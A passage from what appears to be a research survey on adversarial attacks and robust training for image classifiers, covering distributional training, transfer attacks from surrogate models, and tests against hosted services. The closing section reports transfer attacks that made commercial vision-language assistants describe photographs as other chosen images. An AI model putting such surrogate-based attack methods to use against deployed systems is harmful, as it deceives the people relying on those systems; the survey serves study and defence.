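In 2025, Bai and colleagues took five networks that already resisted fixed-budget attacks and trained them on shared-budget attacks for up to 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. They adapted TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the network's output. Two of the networks, the original TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee, had been trained only on CIFAR-10. The other three, by teams led by Gowal, Cui and Wang, had also been trained on extra photographs or 20 million synthetic images.

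The table gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, with both budgets at 8/255 in the maximum norm.

| Network | Unaltered images | Fixed budget | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal, 2020 | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui, 2023 | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
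| Wang, 2023 | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

All five networks improved under the shared budget but became less accurate on unaltered images. The three that had trained on extra data also lost accuracy under the fixed budget, perhaps because the fine-tuning used only the original photographs. Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch on both kinds of attack to avoid this loss, but they did not try it because of the computation involved.

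The results depend heavily on the training settings. The team tried eight combinations for each network, varying the learning rate, how they estimated the gradient average, and whether they retrained the whole network or only its last layer. The table shows the best of the eight. With any of the other seven, Gowal's network had lower shared-budget accuracy than it had without fine-tuning. Retraining the whole of Cui's network at the higher learning rate reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to as low as 57.68%.

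The gains of 7.5 and 9.7 points for the first two networks are too large to come only from picking the best of eight runs. But Bai and colleagues report no comparison with networks fine-tuned for as long on fixed-budget attacks, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. They also tested the networks with the same kind of 20-step attack used in training, and a different shared-budget attack might find more errors. The gains of two to three points under the fixed budget are also uncertain, because the measured accuracy depends on the attack. Before fine-tuning, the TRADES network had 57.05% accuracy under the 20-step attack but 53.08% under AutoAttack.

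### Hedging strategies

Shared-budget attacks also work outside image classification. A bank that sells an option, a contract whose payout depends on a future share price, can trade the shares to offset its possible losses. In deep hedging, a neural network trained on simulated price paths decides how many shares to hold on each date. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) lets an attacker alter the price paths within a shared budget, and measures the size of each change by the largest price difference on any date.

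He et al. ran their main tests on the Heston model, in which both the price and its volatility vary at random. The loss, which measured the average outcome in the worst cases, rose from 1.93 without an attack to 2.45 at a budget of 0.1 and 8.07 at 0.5. They emphasise that small attacks barely change the covariances between prices on different dates. At a budget of 0.01, the covariance matrix changed by 0.14, compared with an original size of about 386, but the loss also rose by only 2%.

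Part of the damage at large budgets came from a better search. At the largest budget, He and colleagues reached a loss of 8.07 by updating the distance and the direction of each path's perturbation separately, compared with 7.54 for the method that Bai and colleagues had used for images.

Adversarial training helped most when data were scarce. With 5,000 training paths, networks trained on attacked prices and volatilities had an average loss of 2.86 on new paths, compared with 6.21 for networks trained ordinarily. The worst loss was 3.60 for the adversarially trained networks and 10.62 for the others. With 100,000 paths, all the methods reached about 1.95. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the parameters of the Heston model by up to 10%.

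This result fits Staib and Jegelka's argument that a shared budget can cover the error from a limited sample. The main comparison is with ordinary training, so the result does not show that the budget has to be shared. Fixed-budget attacks, or a simple penalty on large weights, might reduce overfitting just as well. Anyone who trusts the simulator can generate more paths, so the benefit matters mainly when the data come from real markets.

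He and colleagues tried the method on real prices for five large American companies. They fitted their simulations to data up to 8 March 2020 and tested the strategies on prices from the next day, during the stock market crash at the start of the Covid pandemic. When the simulations used one fixed set of parameters, adversarial training improved the result for every company. For Microsoft, with prices scaled to start at 10, the loss fell from 4.34 to 0.56.

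An older method, which draws the parameters at random from a range of past estimates, reduced Microsoft's loss to 0.22 without any attacks. Adding adversarial training to this method improved the result for three companies and made it slightly worse for two. Each figure comes from a single price path, and all five paths cover the same crash, so these tests are weak evidence for either method.

### Transport maps on CIFAR-10

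Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested their two remedies for wasted movement by training ResNet-18 networks, which are fairly small image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on unaltered images, then for 50 more with one of the methods. Most of the methods penalized the attacker for the squared distance it moved an image but set no limit on that distance. Standard adversarial training instead used PGD, which could move each image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.

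The table gives accuracy in percent. The AutoAttack column uses a fixed budget of 0.5, and the corruption column averages over 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity.

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Monge gap | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 81.92 | – | – |
| PGD | 90.05 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 0.00081 | 659 |
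| Separate ascent | 90.08 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 0.00080 | 1,320 |
| Random particles | 91.03 | 50.37 | 81.10 | 0.00563 | 6,396 |
| Unrestricted network | 89.46 | 44.27 | 77.26 | 0.00325 | 11,051 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 0.00047 | 3,612 |
| Input-convex network | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

Training with the input-convex network gives 7.45 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than PGD training, and multi-start ascent gives 4.21 points more. Both also do better than ordinary training on corrupted images, though ordinary training is the best of all the methods on mild corruptions and on two newer collections of CIFAR-like photographs. On one of these collections, it gets 87.12% right, compared with 82.56% for the input-convex method.

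More computation alone does not explain the improvement. The random-particle method, which moves 32 extra points around each image, takes longer than either remedy but does only about as well as PGD training. The unrestricted network takes the longest and does worst. It has the same depth and width as the input-convex network but can represent maps that move points farther than necessary. Comparing these two networks gives the best evidence in the experiment that the convex structure helps.

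The convex structure may help by making the attack map easier to train rather than by reducing how far inputs move. In an easier test, with a linear classifier on 512 image features, the unrestricted network did almost as well under attack as the convex one, and equally well at the largest budgets. It did worse on unaltered inputs.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that the two most robust methods have the smallest Monge gaps, but the pattern does not extend to the other methods. Random particles have the largest gap in the table, yet they are slightly more robust than PGD training and separate ascent. The input-convex network's gap is almost zero by design, so it doesn't indicate whether the network's attacks are strong.

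The measured waste is also small. Movement was penalized with a weight of 30, so if the researchers measured the gap in the same units as the penalty, the waste lowered separate ascent's objective by only about 0.024. For comparison, a prediction that gives the true label a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.69. A gain of several points more likely comes from finding better endpoints for the images, as multi-start ascent is designed to do, than from reaching the same endpoints with less movement.

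The improvement is also relative to a weak baseline. Bai and colleagues list 19 RobustBench networks at the same Euclidean budget, and all of them keep at least 66% accuracy, compared with 57.71% for the input-convex method. Three are ResNet-18s that keep 74% to 76%, although they were also trained on generated images. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to set a record, and they say their methods can be combined with stronger training recipes. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of the gain would remain.

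The input-convex method takes about six times as long as PGD training, at 56 hours instead of 9 for 50 epochs on four A100 graphics processors. Separate ascent takes only a third as long as the input-convex method, although the paper describes the input-convex method as faster than every other distributionally robust baseline.

The same methods can handle uncertainty about a physical system. In a simulated task, a controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart while an attacker varied the pole's mass and length. The controller trained with the input-convex network kept the pole up longest in every test, including tests with heavier and shorter poles than any in training. The controller trained with multi-start ascent came second.

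### Does agreement between PGD and AutoAttack rule out masking?

The input-convex method's accuracy is 58.11% under PGD and 57.71% under AutoAttack, a difference of 0.4 points, compared with 3.55 points for separate ascent. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that the close agreement "certifies" that the robustness comes from the geometry of the transport map and not from gradient masking.

It is good evidence against the most common kinds of masking. If the network's gradients were too small or too erratic for PGD, AutoAttack would probably have found many more errors.

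But the size of the difference is a poor measure of masking. The difference is 3.11 points for PGD training, in which the 2018 search found no masked gradients. It is largest, at 14.56 points, for the network with no defence. PGD on the cross-entropy can miss adversarial examples on any network, especially one that makes very confident predictions, so the difference partly reflects the weakness of this PGD attack.

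Both attacks can also miss the same adversarial examples, as AutoAttack did with many on the neural ODE defence. As a further check, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues plotted the loss around two test images and found that it rose smoothly towards the adversarial example, but two images out of 10,000 can't rule out problems elsewhere. Even without masking, agreement between two attacks could not show that the transport map caused the robustness. Comparing training methods, as with the convex and unrestricted networks, is a better way to find the cause.

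### Sharing gradients between images

The Distributionally Adversarial Attack of 2018 keeps a fixed perturbation budget for each image but lets the images in a batch influence one another's steps. Zheng and colleagues tested it on networks trained on PGD attacks. The table shows their accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Dataset and budget | Runs per image | PGD | Distributionally Adversarial Attack |
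|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | about 92.5 | about 90.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 | 89.49 | 88.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 1 | 71.5 | 67.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 | 68.54 | 65.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.09 | 44.98 |

The attack's advantage on MNIST shrinks from about 2 points to 0.7 when both attacks can restart 50 times. This is consistent with sharing gradients mainly helping images escape poor local maxima, since restarts do the same. On CIFAR-10, the difference is only 11 images out of 10,000. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the photographs are too varied for a batch to represent the data distribution well.

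On ImageNet, their attack reduced a network's accuracy to 16.43% at 2/255, compared with about 70% under FGSM from a random start. Their attack took 50 steps and FGSM takes one, so most of the difference probably comes from the number of steps, as it did in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments.

### Sampling adversarial examples

A method can also use a probability distribution over the attacked versions of each image. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) chooses these versions at random by taking gradient steps and adding noise to each step. It favours versions with a high loss and a small squared distance from the original. During training, it gives slightly less weight to the images with the highest losses.

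Zhang and colleagues aim to make errors rare under random perturbations rather than to resist the worst perturbation. For a ResNet-18 trained with their method on CIFAR-10, 80.62% of the largest random perturbations they tested caused no error, compared with 77.03% after PGD training. But under a PGD attack, the network's accuracy was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for the PGD-trained network. Zhang and colleagues call this decrease "nominal", but 13 points is a large loss for anyone who expects a deliberate attack.

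The method's theory helps explain this. Zhang and colleagues prove that with exact weights and many samples per image, the training gradient approaches the average gradient under random noise around the image. The weights cancel the attack, so the ideal version of the method amounts to training on noisy images. Earlier work they cite found that such training gives almost no robustness to worst-case attacks.

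The practical version stays adversarial because it uses much weaker weights. In the paper's example setting, two images whose losses differ by 5 get weights that differ by only 0.5%. One network's accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 42.63% when these weights were added to FGSM training. That is a surprisingly large change for such similar weights, and a more likely explanation is that catastrophic overfitting happened in only one of the two runs. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, resistance to random perturbations was 58.99% after PGD training, 63.98% with sampling alone and 67.12% with sampling and weights. Most of the gain came from sampling, even if the weights caused all of the last increase.

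## Experiments with attacks computed on another model

A transfer attack uses inputs computed on a surrogate model S to attack a different target model. If T_S is the attack map computed on S, the target's accuracy under the attack is its ordinary accuracy on T_S#P. As with any attack within the budget, the target's average loss on this distribution can't exceed what a perfect white-box attacker would cause. The distribution doesn't depend on the target, so researchers can compute one set of attacked images and test dozens of models on it. A transfer attack is often the best option against a commercial service whose weights are secret.

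### The gain on the target

Let g_S and g_T be the input gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss at the same input. FGSM on the surrogate adds ε sign(g_S) to the input. To first order, the target's loss rises by

ε g_T·sign(g_S)

A white-box attacker would gain ε‖g_T‖₁, where ‖g_T‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the target's gradient. Suppose that gradient is (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5) and the surrogate's signs are all positive. The white-box attack gains 5ε, and the transfer attack gains ε(3 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 3ε, or 60% as much. Only the second sign is wrong, and that entry makes up 20% of ‖g_T‖₁. The gain falls by twice that share, 40%, because the entry lowers the loss by as much as it would have raised it with the correct sign. In general, if the entries with wrong signs make up a share m of ‖g_T‖₁, the transfer attack achieves 1 − 2m of the white-box gain.

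In high dimensions, even slight agreement between the models is useful. If all the gradient entries have the same size, the effects of random signs mostly cancel, but a surrogate that matches 55% of the signs achieves 10% of the white-box gain. Under the Euclidean norm, the fraction of the white-box gain achieved is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The attack succeeds only if the gain is large enough to change the prediction. In the earlier logistic regression example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the white-box attack lowers the margin of 0.3 by 0.35 and causes an error. An attack computed on a surrogate with the wrong third sign lowers the margin by 0.25, which is 71% of the white-box effect, but the prediction stays correct.

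### Methods that improve transfer

Most methods replace the surrogate's gradient with some kind of average that is meant to be closer to the target's gradient. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a part specific to that model of length 3, with all parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between one surrogate's gradient and the target's is then 0.10. Averaging the gradients of nine surrogates shrinks their model-specific parts to a combined length of 1 and raises the cosine to 0.22. Each additional surrogate would help less, and the cosine could never exceed 0.32, because the target's model-specific part remains unknown.

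Attackers can average in several ways:

- Momentum keeps a running total of the gradients from earlier steps, each divided by its sum norm, and moves along the sign of the total. Directions that recur add up and directions that keep reversing cancel. Later methods also average the gradients at points near the current image.
- Input transformations compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, for example resized, padded or cut into shuffled blocks. A perturbation that works on all the copies depends less on how the surrogate handles one exact arrangement of pixels.
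- Ensembles attack several surrogates at once, by combining their probabilities, scores or losses.
- Sampling over surrogate weights produces many slightly different networks from one. The attacker can continue training at a high learning rate and save the weights along the way, or draw weights from an approximate probability distribution around the trained ones.

Other attackers target the surrogate's internal features instead of its final loss, change how gradients pass backwards through it, or train a network to generate perturbations.

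*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests many of them under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a maximum-norm budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 surrogate. Iterated attacks took ten steps. The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that each group of networks misclassified, calculated from the individual results. The convolutional targets are VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The other four targets are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

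| Attack | ResNet-50 | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| Many transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| Four surrogates | 99.4 | – | 54.4 |
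| Sampled weights (MBA) | 99.8 | – | 71.0 |

The last two rows have no figure for the convolutional targets because the benchmark used those networks as surrogates. MEF searches for a perturbation whose neighbours also have a high loss, so that small differences between models affect the attack less.

The momentum attack succeeds less than half as often on transformer targets as on convolutional ones, while the success rate of OPS falls by only four percentage points. A mismatch between the two kinds of network can't be the only reason for the drop. When the surrogate was a vision transformer, an attack that adjusts its gradients fooled both the convolutional networks and the other transformers about 69% of the time. Older convolutional networks such as VGG-16 may be easier targets.

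Wang, Ge and colleagues found that some newer methods do worse than older methods that the newer methods' inventors had not compared them with. A 2021 method that averages gradients around the image (VMI-FGSM) had an average success rate of 52.7% over all 13 models in the benchmark, including the surrogate. Two later gradient methods averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Most attacks in the benchmark run for the same number of steps but use different amounts of computation, since an attack that averages over 20 copies computes 20 gradients per step.

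The success rates also include errors that the target would have made anyway. On one adversarially trained network, FGSM had a success rate of 40.0%, iterated FGSM 39.7% and the momentum attack 40.6%. These attacks differ greatly in strength, so the similar rates suggest that the network misclassifies many of these images without any attack.

Targeted transfer is much harder. Even with 300 steps, the best attack designed for this purpose made the adversarially trained network choose the target label on only 0.2% of the images. Another such attack fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 100% of the time, but it fooled one of the transformers only 0.9% of the time.

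### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

Iterated FGSM finds far more adversarial examples for the surrogate than FGSM, but it has a lower success rate on every ordinary target in the benchmark. On VGG-16, it succeeds 36.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for FGSM.

An attack that closely follows the surrogate's loss can do worse on the target, because it also follows curves that the target's loss doesn't share. Suppose that changing a pixel by v changes the surrogate's loss by v − 8v², as in the earlier example, and the target's loss by v. With ε = 0.1, FGSM overshoots the surrogate's peak and moves the pixel by 0.1, which raises the target's loss by 0.1. PGD stops near the peak, moving the pixel by 0.06. This raises the surrogate's loss more than FGSM does, but raises the target's loss by only 0.06.

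PGD transfers worse here partly because it moves the pixel less. Similarly, an iterated attack whose steps reverse direction can move many pixels by less than the budget ε, while FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε.

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found that FGSM also transferred better than PGD in malware detection. Their target was a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees and has no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network on the forest's predictions as the surrogate. They represented each file by 30 features, such as its size and the number of functions it imports. FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD at all eight budgets they tried. Its best rate was 52.89%, compared with 45.19% for PGD. They concluded that PGD overfits the surrogate.

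Their figures don't support that explanation well. They report each attack's success rate on the target and the ratio of that rate to its success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the first by the second gives a success rate of about 66% on the surrogate for both attacks at every budget. If PGD had overfitted the surrogate, it should have succeeded more often there than FGSM. PGD's perturbations were also 21.4% shorter in Euclidean length, so FGSM may have done better on the target just because it moved the features further.

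The best success rates are also less impressive than they look. About half of the test files were malicious, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The forest misclassified 11.8% of the files before any attack, and the success rates include such errors. Alevcan and colleagues changed the features directly and did not turn the results back into working programs. Having to produce working programs would limit an attacker much more.

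They recommend single-step attacks for routine testing because they are fast and transfer well. This advice calls for some caution because, on the image benchmark, adding momentum to an iterated attack made it transfer better than FGSM to every ordinary target. With momentum, an attacker can take multiple steps without following the surrogate so closely.

### Aligned gradients and shared features

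For small budgets, the gain formula implies that saying two models have aligned gradients is almost the same as saying that attacks transfer between them. The formula doesn't explain why separately trained models have aligned gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same task learn similar weights.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely input gradients align among four ordinary ImageNet classifiers and four adversarially trained ones of the same general architectures. They replaced each entry of the gradient with its sign, or with zero if the entry was very small, and calculated the cosine between the resulting maps on 100 images. The cosine was close to zero for every pair that included an ordinary classifier and clearly positive for pairs of adversarially trained ones.

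Transfer followed a similar pattern at 4/255. PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network every time, but it fooled the other three ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average. PGD on a robust Swin-B, a type of transformer, fooled a robust ViT-B on 13.6% of the images, about a third of the 42.0% that a white-box attack achieved. Between robust classifiers, plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS, with average success rates of 5.8% and 5.9%, so special transfer methods may add little when the classifiers' gradients are already similar.

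The same pattern appeared in a language model that answers questions about images through a separate image encoder. An attack computed with one robust encoder, FARE, caused errors on 11.6% of the questions when the system used another, SimCLIP. The white-box attack on SimCLIP caused errors on 12.8%. An attack computed with the ordinary CLIP encoder caused none against SimCLIP. Both robust encoders are modified versions of CLIP, and this common origin may have helped the FARE attack transfer, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the CLIP attack didn't transfer.

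These comparisons show that alignment and transfer go together. They don't separate alignment from everything else that adversarial training changes.

One proposed reason for the alignment is that models learn the same features. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) looked for shared features with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction by adding up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. For a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Awad and colleagues argue that many models recognise an ostrich by its body, so a perturbation that damages those features works on many of them, whereas each ordinary model depends on textures of its own.

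The explanation is plausible, but a few example images are weak evidence for it. Awad and colleagues did not measure how much the features of different models overlap, or test whether changing the features changed transfer. Their results show that ordinary models from the same family, such as a small and a large DenseNet, often share adversarial examples. However, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between models with the same architecture. At 4/255, PGD examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of the images, and examples computed on the robust model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

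### Away from the data, or closer to it?

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Models trained on the same data are reliable on images similar to that data and unreliable on others, so an attack that moves an image out of its class's distribution should fool many of them.

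To find the way out, they fine-tuned the surrogate so that its gradient would point along the gradient of log p(x | y), the direction in which images of class y become more common. Nobody knows this density for photographs. But integration by parts removes it from the squared distance between the two gradients and leaves, apart from a constant,

E_P[‖∇ log p_S(y | x)‖² + 2 tr ∇² log p_S(y | x)]

where p_S(y | x) is the surrogate's probability for the true label, and tr ∇² is the sum of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. A random vector gives a cheap estimate of that sum. Zhu and colleagues added the expression to the ordinary classification loss and fine-tuned for 20 passes through ImageNet, at eight hours per pass on one graphics processor.

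With a budget of 16/255, fine-tuning the surrogate raised the success rate of PGD attacks computed on ResNet-50 from 53.00% to 98.26% against VGG-19, and from 3.82% to 58.46% against a vision transformer. A detector of unusual images also scored the attacked images as further from ImageNet than those from ordinary PGD. In the 2026 benchmark, the attack using the fine-tuned surrogate fooled the adversarially trained network on 70.8% of the images, more than any other attack.

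The method clearly works, but perhaps not for the reason that Zhu and colleagues give. The first term in their formula penalises large input gradients, which makes the surrogate smoother and may also make it more robust. To test their explanation, they would need to compare their surrogate with one that is equally smooth but ignores the data distribution. Even for a perfect classifier, the gradients can't match exactly, because by Bayes' rule the gradient of log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(x | y) minus the gradient of log p(x), the log density of all images together.

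Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, start from nearly the opposite idea. They assume that natural images lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Different models tend to have similar decision boundaries near this surface but less similar ones away from it. Iterated attacks drift off the surface and exploit errors that only the surrogate makes.

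Their attack passes each perturbed image through an operation meant to bring it closer to natural images before the surrogate computes the gradient. It also takes a few extra steps to find a good starting perturbation, using copies of the surrogate with slightly different weights. They tested it with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 12 targets and a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Over 16 combinations of existing attacks, it raised the average success rate from 22.52% to 39.28%.

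For plain PGD, the average rose from 15.24% to 20.21% with the image operation alone, to 20.04% with the starting perturbation alone, and to 28.59% with both. These results are weak evidence on whether the manifold matters, because the operation was resizing the image, and random resizing had long been a standard way to improve transfer. Liu and colleagues' other experiments, in which they cleaned the images with a diffusion model, are more relevant because such a model has learned what natural images look like. Some versions added another four or five percentage points but required much more computation.

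The two explanations are partly compatible, because an image can leave its own class's distribution and still look natural if it moves towards another class. Zhu and colleagues' targeted attacks are designed to do this, and at large budgets they added features of corn to an image of a tree frog. Their untargeted attacks are harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' account, because the detector rated the results as unusual among images in general.

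### Do robust models make better surrogates?

Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They concluded that robust models are better surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 models in all and found that robust surrogates are better only if the target is also robust.

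The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the targets misclassified. Of Fenaux and colleagues' robust surrogates, it includes only the one with the median robust accuracy.

| Surrogate → target | Awad, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Fenaux, ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 67.1 | 77.4 | 57.4 |
| Robust → ordinary | 73.4 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| Ordinary → robust | 51.9 | 14.8 | 30.0 |
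| Robust → robust | 86.8 | 21.3 | 32.6 |

In both studies, attacks computed on robust surrogates caused more errors in robust targets than attacks computed on ordinary surrogates did. The difference looks small in Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet results because the robust targets misclassified 28.3% of the images before any attack. The attacks raised that rate by 1.7 percentage points with ordinary surrogates and 4.2 with the robust one. On CIFAR-10, the increases were 2.5 and 9.0 points, respectively.

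The studies disagree about ordinary targets, most likely because they used different perturbation budgets. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against perturbations of only 2/255, then attacked them with perturbations eight times as large. Attacks that large easily fool the surrogate, and the gradients they follow may point to features that many models share. Fenaux and colleagues took their robust models from RobustBench and attacked them at the budgets used in its rankings. Those models were built to resist attacks of that size, and an attack that barely works on its own surrogate is unlikely to work well on other models.

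The results of Wang, Zheng and colleagues fit this account. At an attack budget of 16/255, attacks computed with PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for those computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, PGD attacks computed on a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary version on only 5.6% of the images. But these tests also differ in architecture, and nobody has yet varied the attack budget and the surrogate's training budget separately on one set of models.

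The LGV attack was an exception in Fenaux and colleagues' study. It continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, and it raised the error of ordinary CIFAR-10 models by up to 89.5 points even with a robust surrogate. The extra training is not adversarial, so it probably removed most of the surrogate's robustness before the attack began.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates work better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy, drew one at random from each tenth of the list, and used each one to attack all the other defended models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They concluded that the surrogate's robustness matters little.

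This does not contradict Awad and colleagues, because they compared robust models with ordinary ones. The test is also too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship. With ten surrogates, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. A correlation would also miss a pattern in which slightly robust surrogates work best and very robust ones worse. That pattern is worth testing because Awad and colleagues used weakly trained models.

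The choice of surrogate also matters to defenders, who might want to hide whether their model is robust. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game. With one of the strongest attacks on ImageNet, an attacker who knows that the target is robust picks a robust surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender secretly uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can cause an error rate of at most 36.07%. Secrecy lowers the error rate by only 0.34 percentage points, and it requires the defender to sometimes deploy a model with no defence. Across nine attacks and two datasets, it never lowered the rate by more than 1.04 points, and in seven of the 18 cases it didn't lower it at all.

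### Permissive tests

Transfer research often uses untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this combination overstates transfer, because perturbations this large may damage the image so much that many models fail for unrelated reasons. They repeated several attacks under stricter conditions, using only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the table gives the average success rate in percent on three other ordinary classifiers.

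| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

Despite the low rates at 4/255, OPS still fooled the surrogate on 96.4% of the images in the untargeted tests at that budget, and MEF fooled it on all of them.

By the gain formula, a quarter of the budget gives about a quarter of the gain, even if the surrogate and the target share exactly the same weakness. Lower success at 4/255 therefore doesn't by itself show that the success at 16/255 came from general damage to the images. PGD had the same 16/255 budget as OPS but fooled the targets only 6.2% of the time, so perturbations of that size don't automatically ruin an image. OPS may still produce patterns that damage images more than PGD's do.

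Targeted attacks are a better test, because a model will seldom give a merely damaged image one particular label out of 1,000. The 11.7% for OPS shows that some of its transfer comes from weaknesses the models share, not just from damage to the image. But two models can share a weakness and still mislabel the same image differently, so targeted tests probably understate how much the models have in common.

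Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Their attacker computed the gradient through a fast diffusion-based purifier and transferred the result to eight others. At 4/255, the attack caused errors on 58.0% to 96.2% of the images. Their own test was permissive in one respect, because the same ResNet-50 classified the images in every case and the attacker had full access to it. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

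The choice of surrogate purifier still made a large difference. The attack computed through the fast diffusion-based purifier fooled the classifier behind DiffPure, a strong diffusion-based purifier, on 63.6% of the images, while an attack computed through a simple averaging filter fooled it on 7.4%. A stronger purifier can remove much of a perturbation that survives only a weak filter.

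## What has been observed on systems in use

Researchers have run gradient-based attacks against live commercial services and reported high success rates. These results do not show that criminals use such attacks, and records of real attacks contain little evidence that they do.

### Hosted classifiers in 2016

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They could send images and read the predicted labels but not see the models' weights. They trained a surrogate on those labels and used FGSM on it to craft the attacked images. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the attacked MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm, compared with about 5% of ordinary digits. The error rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016)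 notes that neither Amazon nor Google had disclosed what kind of model its service trained.

The surrogate did not have to be accurate. One version started from 100 digits that the team drew on a laptop trackpad and classified only 67% of test digits correctly. Attacks computed on it still fooled MetaMind's model 78.72% of the time.

The services were real, but nobody relied on these models. Papernot and colleagues had uploaded the training data to their own accounts and let each service train a classifier automatically. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in these tests from Cloud Vision, which Google trained on its own data. The perturbation budget was also almost ten times 8/255, which is too large for most photographs, though not for images of digits.

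### Commercial vision-language models

In a more recent test, *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten commercial models that describe images and answer questions about them. They computed the perturbations on three openly available CLIP encoders, and tried to make each model describe a photograph as if it were a different image they had chosen. A language model then scored how similar the attacked model's description of the perturbed photograph was to its description of the chosen image. They counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

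At a budget of 16/255, the average success rate was 77.1%, ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. The table shows the rates in percent for the six models also tested at smaller budgets.

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 83.2 |
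| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |

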